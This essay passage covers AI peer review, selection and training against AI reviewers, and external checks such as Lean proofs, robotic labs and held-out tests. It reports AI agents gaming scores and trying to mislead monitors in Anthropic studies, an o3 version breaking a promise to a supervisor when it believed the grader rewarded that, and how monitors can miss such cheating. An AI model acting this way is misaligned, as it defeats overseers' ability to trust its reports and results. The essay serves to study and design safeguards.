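*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated a conference. A research agent received the keywords of 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and wrote papers on the same topics. An AI review process with three reviewers, an author reply and a summary by an "area chair" then scored both the human and AI papers. Papers that averaged at least 6 out of 10 were accepted.

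The process accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. The average scores were only 0.28 points apart, but many papers were close to the acceptance threshold. In matched pairs, the AI paper won 66% of the time and the human paper 26%.

To save time, Li and colleagues had the agent predict its results instead of running experiments, so the AI reviewers preferred papers whose evidence was invented. DeepSeek models also both wrote and reviewed the papers, although the pattern persisted when GPT-4o, Qwen and Gemini models reviewed them.

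In the 15 pairs where the AI reviewers rated the AI paper furthest ahead of the human paper, human judges preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%. This shows that some of the AI verdicts were badly wrong, but it probably exaggerates the typical error, because we would expect the largest mistakes among the largest leads.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied real conferences instead, with more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from AI, and counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. They then compared the scores that AI-assisted and human reviews gave:

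| ICLR comparison | Extra points from AI-assisted reviews, human papers | Extra points, AI-assisted papers | Apparent favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Only papers with both kinds of review | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Only accepted papers | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

AI-assisted papers were weaker on average, and AI-assisted reviews scored weak papers more leniently, whoever wrote them. This could produce the apparent favouritism in the first row. For example, suppose a reviewer adds half a point to every weak paper and nothing to the rest, regardless of who wrote them. If 60% of AI papers and 20% of human papers are weak, AI papers gain 0.3 points on average and human papers gain 0.1.

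The second row avoids most of this problem by comparing reviews of the same paper. The apparent favouritism falls to 0.10 points. Both this difference and the 0.13 points among accepted papers could be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues also set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of quality. AI-assisted reviews gave the weakest papers 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews did, but this gap disappeared for better papers.

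They conclude that AI-assisted reviewers are lenient toward weak papers in general and don't favour AI-assisted papers in particular. They could still have missed some favouritism, because each quality group had only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers. One of their analyses did find extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers of middling quality.

Both studies can be right because they compared different things. Most of the AI-assisted papers in Sharma and colleagues' study probably describe real research by people who had help with the writing, and a human reviewer was responsible for each score. In the simulation, AI alone wrote and scored the papers.

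Leniency can't fully explain the simulation's results, though, because a lenient reviewer might score a weak AI paper as highly as a good human one but wouldn't usually score it higher. Li and colleagues suggest that writing style explains the rest. When they had a model polish 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) supports this explanation. It had six AI reviewers score confident and hesitant rewrites of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Nearly all the reviewers scored the confident versions higher, for both accepted and rejected papers.

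In a closed loop, leniency may be as harmful as favouritism. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews, it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7 regardless of quality, so a higher threshold wouldn't do much to separate good papers from bad ones. Newer models may do better, and models differ in generosity. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* found phrases such as "highly recommend" in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model and 16 of 50 by a GPT model, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

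### Choosing the best of many drafts

Even if an author and a reviewer start with unrelated mistakes, using the reviewer to choose among drafts creates a link between them.

Suppose a research agent writes 100 drafts whose true quality averages 5 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The reviewer's score is the true quality plus a random error, also with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 0.7. The highest of 100 scores is typically 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winning draft scores about 6.8.

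Because quality and error vary equally, they contribute equally to this lead of 1.8 points. The winner's true quality is therefore about 5.9. In general, if both follow a normal distribution, the real share of the apparent excellence is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Selection helped, since the winner is better than the average draft. But the reviewer overrates the winner by nearly a point, even though the reviewer's errors average zero over all 100 drafts.

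A second reviewer with unrelated errors would give the winner about 5.9, which would expose the problem. If the second reviewer's errors had a correlation of 0.56 with the first's, it would give about 6.4 and seem to confirm most of the original score. (I borrow the 0.56 from Hossain and colleagues' judges, who made a different kind of decision, so this is only an illustration.)

### Training on the reviewer's verdicts

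Training can make the problem worse. Suppose a research agent makes ten kinds of mistake equally often, and its reviewer recognises eight of them. If developers train the agent to win the reviewer's approval, those eight gradually disappear. The papers get much better, but the reviewer can't recognise the mistakes that remain. It now approves every paper, so its approval no longer helps anyone tell sound papers from flawed ones.

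*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early system, shows how far a reviewer's scores can drift from human judgement. The researchers trained one model to review papers, using real ICLR reviews, and another to write them. The writer produced three papers from each list of references, the reviewer scored them, and the researchers trained the writer to prefer the highest-scoring paper to the lowest-scoring one. They then repeated the process with new papers. The experimental results in the papers were invented to save time, as in Li and colleagues' simulation.

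This reviewer gave single papers from the trained writer an average score of 5.36. When the researchers took the best of 100, the average rose to 7.02, well above the 5.69 that the same reviewer gave to human papers accepted by leading conferences. But three human experts gave papers chosen this way an average of only 4.8. For comparison, human reviewers gave the average ICLR submission 5.5 and the average accepted paper 6.4.

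The reviewer's score was therefore about 2.2 points higher than the experts'. For papers by The AI Scientist, which had not trained against this reviewer, the gap was 0.7 points. The comparison is rough because the experts read ten papers from each system. Most of the extra gap probably comes from choosing the best of 100, since reinforcement learning had raised the average score the reviewer gave by only 0.24 points.

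A model can also learn more generally to do whatever earns a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It is hard to measure because a model that aims for a high score from its grader (the automated process that scores its work) usually behaves the same way as a model that aims to do what its developers intended.

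Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model follows its grader or its developers by changing what it believed each wanted. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that had included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that said the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, each leaning toward what it thinks the grader rewards, the model is following the grader over its developers.

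In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then needed that tool to finish the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

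The late version was more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to score well, and much less honest when it expected honesty to score badly. Good behaviour under one grader was therefore poor evidence of how the model would behave under another.

The tests involved coding tasks and unfinished models, so they don't show that a research agent would treat an AI reviewer this way. But a research agent rewarded for approval would be under similar pressure. It might learn to leave the 39 failed attempts out of the tomato paper because papers that omit failed attempts score better. Its papers' flaws would then mostly be the kinds the reviewer is worst at catching, and the reviewer's record on ordinary papers would be little guide to how well it catches those.

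### Can reviewers be kept independent?

Using a reviewer from another company is the simplest precaution, but it does little to reduce shared mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues also found almost no difference between companies among the strongest models. The precaution is still sensible, especially since Epoch AI found that models prefer their own work to better work by people. King and Worthington took it when they had GPT-5.5 compare Claude's reviews with human ones.

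Combining strong and weak models makes a panel's judges more independent, but not consistently more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. The combined panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three best judges on one set of questions (91.5% against 93.3%) and more accurate on another (71.3% against 68.0%).

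A second reviewer can add very little even when its mistakes are independent of the first's. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in astrophysics papers and gave several models the same one-sentence instruction to review them. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Even if their misses were independent, the two together would find only about 65%.

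Changing reviewers regularly might also help. An agent then has less opportunity to learn one reviewer's quirks, and a new reviewer won't repeat the chance errors that made a draft win. But the agent can still learn the weaknesses that all the reviewers share, such as a preference for confident writing. Højmark and colleagues point out that an agent can score well in many settings by working out what the grader rewards, so using a variety of graders may not discourage this strategy.

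A stronger precaution is to keep one reviewer out of training and selection. The Stanford reviewer was held out this way for ScientistTwo, and its verdicts showed when further revision had stopped helping. Such a reviewer stays useful only while nobody uses its verdicts to improve the system. If developers try 100 versions of a research agent and keep the one this reviewer rates highest, they repeat the best-of-100 problem.

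A fully closed loop can't reserve a separate reviewer for auditing, because every verdict that matters in the loop also influences the next round. People could audit the loop with such a reviewer, but they would have to act on its findings, and the loop would then no longer be fully closed. The reviewer would also still make any mistakes it shared with the agent from the start.

Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the shared mistakes with a small set of examples that have trusted answers. For paper reviews, these could be studies with known flaws, including flaws that research agents introduced and failed to notice. The results would show whether a panel of five reviewers is equivalent to four independent reviewers or only one and a half. However, someone has to identify the flaws without relying on the same models.

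Giving a reviewer different evidence may help more than switching to a different model. Zubeldia and colleagues built a system that must fetch and read the papers a study cites. On astrophysics papers, it found 47% of the planted citation errors, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead on machine-learning papers, where the other models seemed to have learned the literature already. Similarly, a reviewer that can read the agent's logs may catch the flaw in the tomato paper even if the same model wrote the paper.

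## What can check a result from outside the loop?

An AI reviewer with the agent's logs has better evidence than one with only the paper, but its verdict is still an opinion. An external check can overrule that opinion. Ding and colleagues compare checks by asking whether passing one means that the claim is true, and whether an agent could pass without the claim being true. They rank proof checkers highest and a model's own judgement lowest. A simplified version of their ranking, with held-out tests added, looks like this:

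| Check | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement says what people meant, and whether it matters |
| Executable test | The program works on the cases tried | Cases that nobody tried |
| Physical experiment | The measurement fits the claim | Whether something else fits it equally well |
| Held-out test | The method works on new data of the same kind | Whether it works on other kinds of data |
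| Human judgement | An informed person finds the claim convincing | Mistakes that people tend to miss |
| A model's opinion | A model finds the claim convincing | Mistakes that models tend to miss, including the author's |

The order is only a guide. A careless experiment can provide weaker evidence than a good held-out test, and most scientific questions can't be answered by a proof.

### Proof checkers

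A proof in a mathematics journal skips steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer usually checks a formal proof because it has so many steps. Lean is the program mathematicians use most for this. A small part of it, called the *kernel*, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

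Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Nobody has to read the whole proof to know that the theorem is true. If Claude had made a mistake in line nine million, the kernel would have rejected that step, however plausible it looked. The kernel checks only whether each step follows the rules, so it doesn't matter whether the prover is brilliant, careless or dishonest.

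People do have to trust the kernel, which is software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike in bugs discovered in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent attempt this unless somebody asked it to.

The usual precaution is to run a proof through several checkers written by different people, which are unlikely to share a bug. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted the Riemann proof, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers have been formally proved, relative to standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. The checks used an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, in case the original contained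 malicious code.

An agent could also cheat by adding the conclusion as an axiom. Sutherland (2026) ruled this out in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* by confirming that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared the proof's copy of Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, with the official one and found the files identical.

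Using several checkers works much better than using a panel of AI reviewers. The checkers all apply the same precise rules, so any disagreement between them points to a bug that somebody can find and fix. When two AI reviewers disagree about a paper, it may be unclear what would even settle it.

### Does the theorem say what people meant?

A proof checker can't check whether the formal statement matches the theorem people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is the claim that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is wrong because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

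That slip is fairly harmless because it makes the statement false, so nobody could prove it. A slip that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone requires the numbers to be positive and means to add that *c* is larger than *a*, which is true of any solution, but types the inequality backwards. The statement then covers only cases where *c* is smaller than *a*, so *cⁿ* is smaller than *aⁿ* alone and the equation obviously fails. Lean would accept a short proof of this, but the proof would establish almost nothing about Fermat's theorem.

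The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained a statement of it that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

Other theorems need far more checking by people. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry in algebra. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the *sporadic groups*, the exceptional cases in that list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

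Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did, but someone who read only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

### Which theorems matter?

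Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is important. It would accept a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This mattered less when formal proofs took so much work that people wrote them only for theorems they cared about. Hales says that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If this continues, mathematicians will have many more correct theorems than they can study, and will have to choose which ones to study.

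Mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main computer checks and began writing a readable guide to the proof with several AI models. The guide's second draft is 265 pages long and still assumes 13 intermediate claims. So mathematicians can be confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true long before anyone understands the proof well enough to use its ideas elsewhere.

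### Executable tests

An executable test runs a program and checks whether the result meets a requirement. It can be as decisive as a proof when the result is easy to verify. If an agent reports the factors of a large number, anyone can multiply them to check. Ding and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, in which a language model proposed programs and an automatic evaluator ran them. FunSearch made advances in mathematics without anyone having to trust the language model's judgement.

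Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, a test of 100 random inputs will miss the fault about 90% of the time. If 300 random inputs all pass, we can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but only for inputs like the ones we tried. The calculation also assumes that the agent didn't know the test inputs in advance, since it could then have written a program that handles those 300 and little else.

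Rerunning a study's code, as the audits of ScientistTwo did, is also an executable test, and the flawed tomato study would pass it.

### Physical experiments

An experiment can show that an agent is wrong, however many models agree with it. Adam's hypotheses about yeast, for example, had to fit how the yeast grew. But measurements have to be interpreted, and interpretation was the problem at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic materials.

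*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a laboratory that tries to make materials from databases of those that calculations predict to be stable. Models trained on published recipes suggest up to five ways to make each material, and robots mix the powders, heat them and grind the product.

The lab then measures the resulting powder by *X-ray diffraction*. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models compare the pattern with those expected from the target and from known materials, and estimate how much of the powder is the target. If the target makes up half the powder or less, another algorithm uses the result to choose the next recipe, without needing human approval.

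A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, and the original paper reported 41 new materials from 58 targets. A few months later, Leeman, Liu and colleagues reviewed the results and concluded that none of the materials was new (*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, 2024).

One of their main objections concerned disorder. In an ordered crystal, each kind of atom has its own positions, while in a disordered one, two kinds of atom share the same positions at random. The databases list only ordered versions, because the calculations can't represent a position that is half one atom and half another. Real materials are often disordered, and chemists may have known the disordered version for decades.

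X-ray diffraction can't always distinguish an ordered material from a disordered one, especially when the atoms have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues found that two-thirds of A-Lab's claimed successes were probably known materials in disordered form. Other diffraction patterns fitted mixtures of known materials better than they fitted the target.

Even when a measurement is accurate, a match with the target material is weak evidence that the material was made if a known material would match almost as often. Suppose a chemist thinks there is a 20% chance that a powder is the new ordered material and an 80% chance that it is the known disordered one. If the ordered material would match the expected pattern 95% of the time and the disordered one 90% of the time, a match raises the probability that the powder is the new material from 20% to only 21%.

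In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) accepted part of the criticism. They wrote that "novel" had meant new to the lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one material that had mistakenly been included in the training data and reanalysed the other 40 by hand. They confirmed the lab's conclusion for 36 and found the other four inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this reanalysis.

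Leeman and colleagues found no new materials, while the corrected paper still reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, partly because the two teams counted different things. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in either ordered or partly disordered form. Leeman and colleagues don't count a disordered form that chemists already knew as a discovery. Some disagreement remains, because they also thought that A-Lab had misidentified most of its products. The corrected results are decent evidence that A-Lab can make materials that people ask for, but they no longer support the claim that it discovered dozens of new ones.

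The same difficulty appears in later work. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes attempts to make 34 predicted materials. Three formed a stable ordered structure that nobody had reported before. The paper also describes an AI-proposed material whose disordered form chemists had already made in 1971.

Better measurements would help. The same paper says researchers should fit both ordered and disordered models to the diffraction data. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends adding independent kinds of measurement, and counting attempted, reported and confirmed materials separately.

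A-Lab's more recent work relies more on people. For *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset of reactions from the lab, researchers checked the automated readings and redid the wrong ones by hand. This makes the results more trustworthy but brings back some of the human work the lab was meant to save.

### Held-out tests

A held-out test suits claims that a method will work on new cases. Suppose the two tomato programs are about 83% accurate on the growers' 2,000 photographs. Chance would typically shift the difference between them by about 1.2 percentage points, so a real gain of four points would stand out. The test would still not show whether darkening helps with photographs from another country or of another crop.

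An experiment by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic shows how much can depend on which new data researchers use. They gave a team of research agents the problem of *weak-to-strong supervision*, training a strong AI model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are.

In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The weak model labelled examples, often wrongly, and the strong model learned from these labels. If the strong model simply copies the weak model, it will repeat its mistakes. A good training method gets the strong model to use abilities it already has to predict more accurately than the weak model.

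Wen and colleagues measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher).

"Method" is the strong model's score after training with the new method, and "ceiling" is its score after training on correct labels. For example, if the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

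Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' work took only five days because they worked in parallel and shared their findings. In the example above, the two scores would correspond to accuracies of about 65% and 79%.

The 0.97 is an impressive result, but the test was not strictly held out. Although the agents couldn't see the correct answers, they could optimise against the test by submitting predictions as often as they liked and seeing how well they scored. They also gamed the score, and kept finding unexpected new ways to do so after the researchers patched the old ones. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) says that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

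Trying the methods on different problems was a better test. The researchers applied two of the agents' best methods to judging answers to mathematics problems and judging computer code, allowing themselves to adjust only the settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about twice that of the human-tuned methods. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on what the strong model could do without training, and that the model was much weaker at code.

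They also tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained only 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect their way of getting the model to express its preferences was too simple, and one failed attempt doesn't show that the method can't work at this scale. Still, the result shows that a score of nearly 1 on small models was little guide to how the method would do on the models Anthropic sells.

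Testing on data from a different source can also miss a problem. Wen and colleagues included such data in their original tests, but some of the agents' shortcuts in mathematics and code still worked because the data contained the same accidental patterns. They therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

### Human judgement

Anthropic calls weak-to-strong supervision a *crisp task*, because it has a clear measure of success. A *fuzzy task* has no such measure, and experts may disagree on whether someone has done it well. For fuzzy tasks, the only external check may be a person's judgement.

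People are not always good at judging research ideas. Ding and colleagues describe an experiment in which experts, who didn't know which ideas came from AI, rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. When researchers in a follow-up study carried out both kinds of idea, high novelty ratings were a poor guide to how well the ideas worked.

People's judgement also depends on what they can see. In another study that Ding and colleagues discuss, people gave feedback to a coding agent after seeing only what its programs produced. The agent never fully completed a task. The same visible fault could have many causes in the code, so the feedback didn't identify what to fix. The agent made progress again once the feedback drew on the code itself.

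Ding and colleagues rank expert judgement sixth of eight kinds of evidence, well below physical experiments. That seems too low when experts have the underlying data. A-Lab ran physical experiments, but it took chemists looking at the same diffraction patterns to see that known materials might explain them. People also have to decide questions that no measurement can settle, such as whether a formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis or whether a disordered version of a material counts as new.

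A person's approval is much less informative if all we know is that they clicked "accept". Ding and colleagues point out that the record is the same whether the person examined the work carefully or not at all.

### A model's opinion

A model's opinion comes last because it can be consistent and still wrong. Ding and colleagues cite an audit in which AI judges gave similar verdicts when asked again, but the verdicts depended heavily on the order of the options. Repeating the question would make such a judge look more reliable than it is.

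Still, a model's criticism can be very useful when somebody can verify it. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a person for people to read. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it, according to Torres. If a model flags a particular step as invalid, a mathematician can check that step instead of trusting the model.

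If the model had instead marked all 940 pages as correct, a mathematician would have had to read all of them to confirm it. This difference is a good reason to use AI reviewers to find possible errors, even where their approval should carry little weight.

### How often research agents face external checks

Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 20 (83%) release their code, but only nine (38%) release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A *seed* fixes the random choices a program makes, and a *trace* records the agent's steps.

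A method for checking whether a result is new is reported for the same proportion of systems, nine of 24. More systems, 16 of the 24, have a published explanation of how the reported results were selected.

None of the 22 systems from the language-model era showed an external check inside the loop. A materials system called MASTER came fairly close, but it worked towards a computed score, and nothing physical could change its direction during the run. A human expert looked at the results only after the run had finished.

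These figures have several limitations:

- One person did the main coding, from the full text of each paper. The second person, who re-coded ten of the systems, read only the abstracts, which rarely mention seeds or traces.
- The two coders agreed 90% of the time on what a system had released, but only 60% of the time on how it checked novelty and whether it disclosed its selection of results. The release figures are therefore more reliable than the others.
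- Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs. The share of systems whose results an outsider could actually reproduce may be lower than 38%.
- The sample is small and consists mostly of AI research. One more system releasing its seeds would raise the 38% to 42%.

Language models can work with external checks, as AutoCog does, and the finding about loops doesn't contradict this. A-Lab, which is not among the 24 systems, used its diffraction results to guide its choice of recipes.

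Ding and colleagues argue that research agents are most common where checks are weakest and least common where they are strongest. Their search for systems ended in June 2026, before OpenAI's 722 papers and the Riemann proof, so this pattern probably no longer holds for mathematics. Even in mathematics, the checks don't cover everything. A sign error has already led to the retraction of three of OpenAI's papers, none of which came with Lean code.

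## Who checks the checkers, and how credibility is earned

External checks cover only part of research. For the rest, people have to trust a reviewer, and reviewers make mistakes too. An editor who doubts an AI review of the tomato paper could ask a second AI to evaluate the review, but would then need a reason to trust the second AI, and the same would be true of a third.

This is a *regress*, a chain in which each check depends on another. Human science has one too. Editors choose reviewers and committees choose editors, but nobody examines every link, and the chain ends with people whose reliability nobody has proved.

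Extra layers of AI review can still help if each catches some flaws the others missed. Correlated errors limit the gain, though, and people can't tell from another approval how many flaws are left. At some point, they need a reason for trust besides another AI's approval.

### Where checking can stop

An external check is the best stopping point where one exists. Somebody still has to confirm that the growers' new photographs suit the question and that the agent never saw them. But this is much less work than reviewing every paper, because one set of photographs can test quite a few studies before agents start to overfit to it.

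An AI reviewer's track record is the next best evidence after checking its work directly. Suppose a reviewer approved 500 studies, and external checks of all 500 later found that 475 held up. An editor could then put some trust in its next approval without checking that study too. Testing the reviewer on studies with planted errors builds a record faster, but it covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

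A reviewer's track record can mislead if it comes from easier cases, such as clinical trial reports or papers written by people. AI reviewers, unlike human reviewers, may also be obsolete before anyone knows how good they were, if replications take two years and companies replace their models every few months. A model's successor may well be better, but it has no track record of its own.

Random audits can give an answer sooner. People pick some of the approved studies at random and examine each one thoroughly, including its data, code and logs. If a fraction *p* of all approved studies are flawed, the chance that *n* random audits include no flawed study is

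(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if auditors find no flaws in *n* studies, they can be 95% confident that the flaw rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Sixty clean audits give a limit of 5%, and 300 give a limit of 1%. If one of the 300 audits finds a flaw, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

The number of audits needed to put an upper limit on the flaw rate hardly depends on how many studies the AI produces. Three hundred audits that find no flaws give about the same limit for 3,000 studies as for three million, so auditing is one of the few kinds of human checking that can keep up with AI. But a 1% flaw rate means 30 flawed studies out of 3,000 and 30,000 out of three million.

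The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every flaw they come across. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles, because a flaw rate of 10% then looks just like a rate of 5%. The last column of this table uses 27%, the share of planted errors that human reviewers found in the 2008 study of clinical trial reports:

| Audits that find no flaw | Limit if auditors recognise every flaw | If they recognise half | If they recognise 27% |
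|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 10% | 19% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Some flaws are much harder to spot. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw. If auditors did this badly, 300 audits might find nothing even if nearly 80% of the studies had such a flaw. Auditors with full logs and plenty of time should do far better than busy reviewers, but at two days per audit, 300 audits would take one person nearly three years.

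The sample must also be random, and the agent must not be able to tell which studies people will audit. The limit applies only to the system that produced the audited studies, so a new model needs new audits.

The chain of checks can also end with a person who is accountable for the result. Someone who could lose a job or a reputation has a reason to check, and other people know whom to hold responsible. But accountability alone doesn't make the result more likely to be true, and it works only if the person can find the problems.

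Tools can make checking easier. In a test of Paper Pilot, Jha and colleagues asked language models to write about topics and pressed them to cover everything. Without special rules, the models invented up to 25% of their citations and never pointed out a gap in the evidence. When every claim had to rest on approved evidence, they invented none and left visible placeholders where evidence was missing. A person can easily act on a placeholder, but has to look up an invented citation to discover that it's fake.

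### A monitored team of research agents

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) shows how several of these safeguards work together. In the study, research agents looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and giving in to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

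Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes, received a score and shared the result with the other agents before trying again.

Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper explaining the method and the reasons for it. The system froze this paper before anyone saw a result and later posted it with the score, so the agent couldn't change its explanation to fit the result. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for much the same reason.

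An AI monitor then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a more capable model. Another monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the paper misdescribed it or left out an important detail. Approval covered only that exact code, so any edit required new approval.

A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each one, it calculated what share of the gap the method had closed between the original model's score and a perfect score. It combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. An agent therefore couldn't do well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

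The agents never saw the test questions, and each behaviour also had a held-out benchmark that they didn't know about. The operating system blocked access to the held-out data, so keeping it hidden didn't depend on the agents choosing not to look.

For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

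Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. These ideas covered seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. This comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

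People still chose what to measure, and everything else depended on that choice. In a related experiment, agents trained a larger model on ten safety measures at once. Their highest-scoring attempt reached 48 points, but the system rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. The best accepted attempt reached 22. Chen and colleagues had expected this shortcut and set up a test for it, without which the least helpful model would have won.

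### What did the monitoring miss?

After the runs, Chen and colleagues used AI to search the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. Claude Sonnet 5 read each record in pieces, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever looked suspicious. Chen and colleagues excluded the 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%) found to involve cheating.

In 26 of the 39 runs, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score through random variation. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor about its plan. Some runs involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its behaviour, and the study reports no methods from any of them.

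The search found cheating in 2.4% of runs, but the actual rate may differ. Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the monitor that read the code and the final judge of the suspicious runs. If it fails to recognise some shortcut as cheating, it could take that shortcut as a researcher and approve it as a monitor. Sonnet 5 is a different model, but the same company trained it.

Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the search found most of the cheating, because when Opus 4.8 misbehaves, its reasoning still tends to reveal its intentions. Anthropic adds that this might not hold for future models. The argument is reasonable but somewhat circular, because a search that relies on written reasoning will mostly find the cheating that appears there. The cases it finds can't show how often agents cheat without writing about it.

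One better way to estimate what a search misses is to plant known cheating in some records and measure how much of it the monitor finds, though this has the usual weakness of planted errors.

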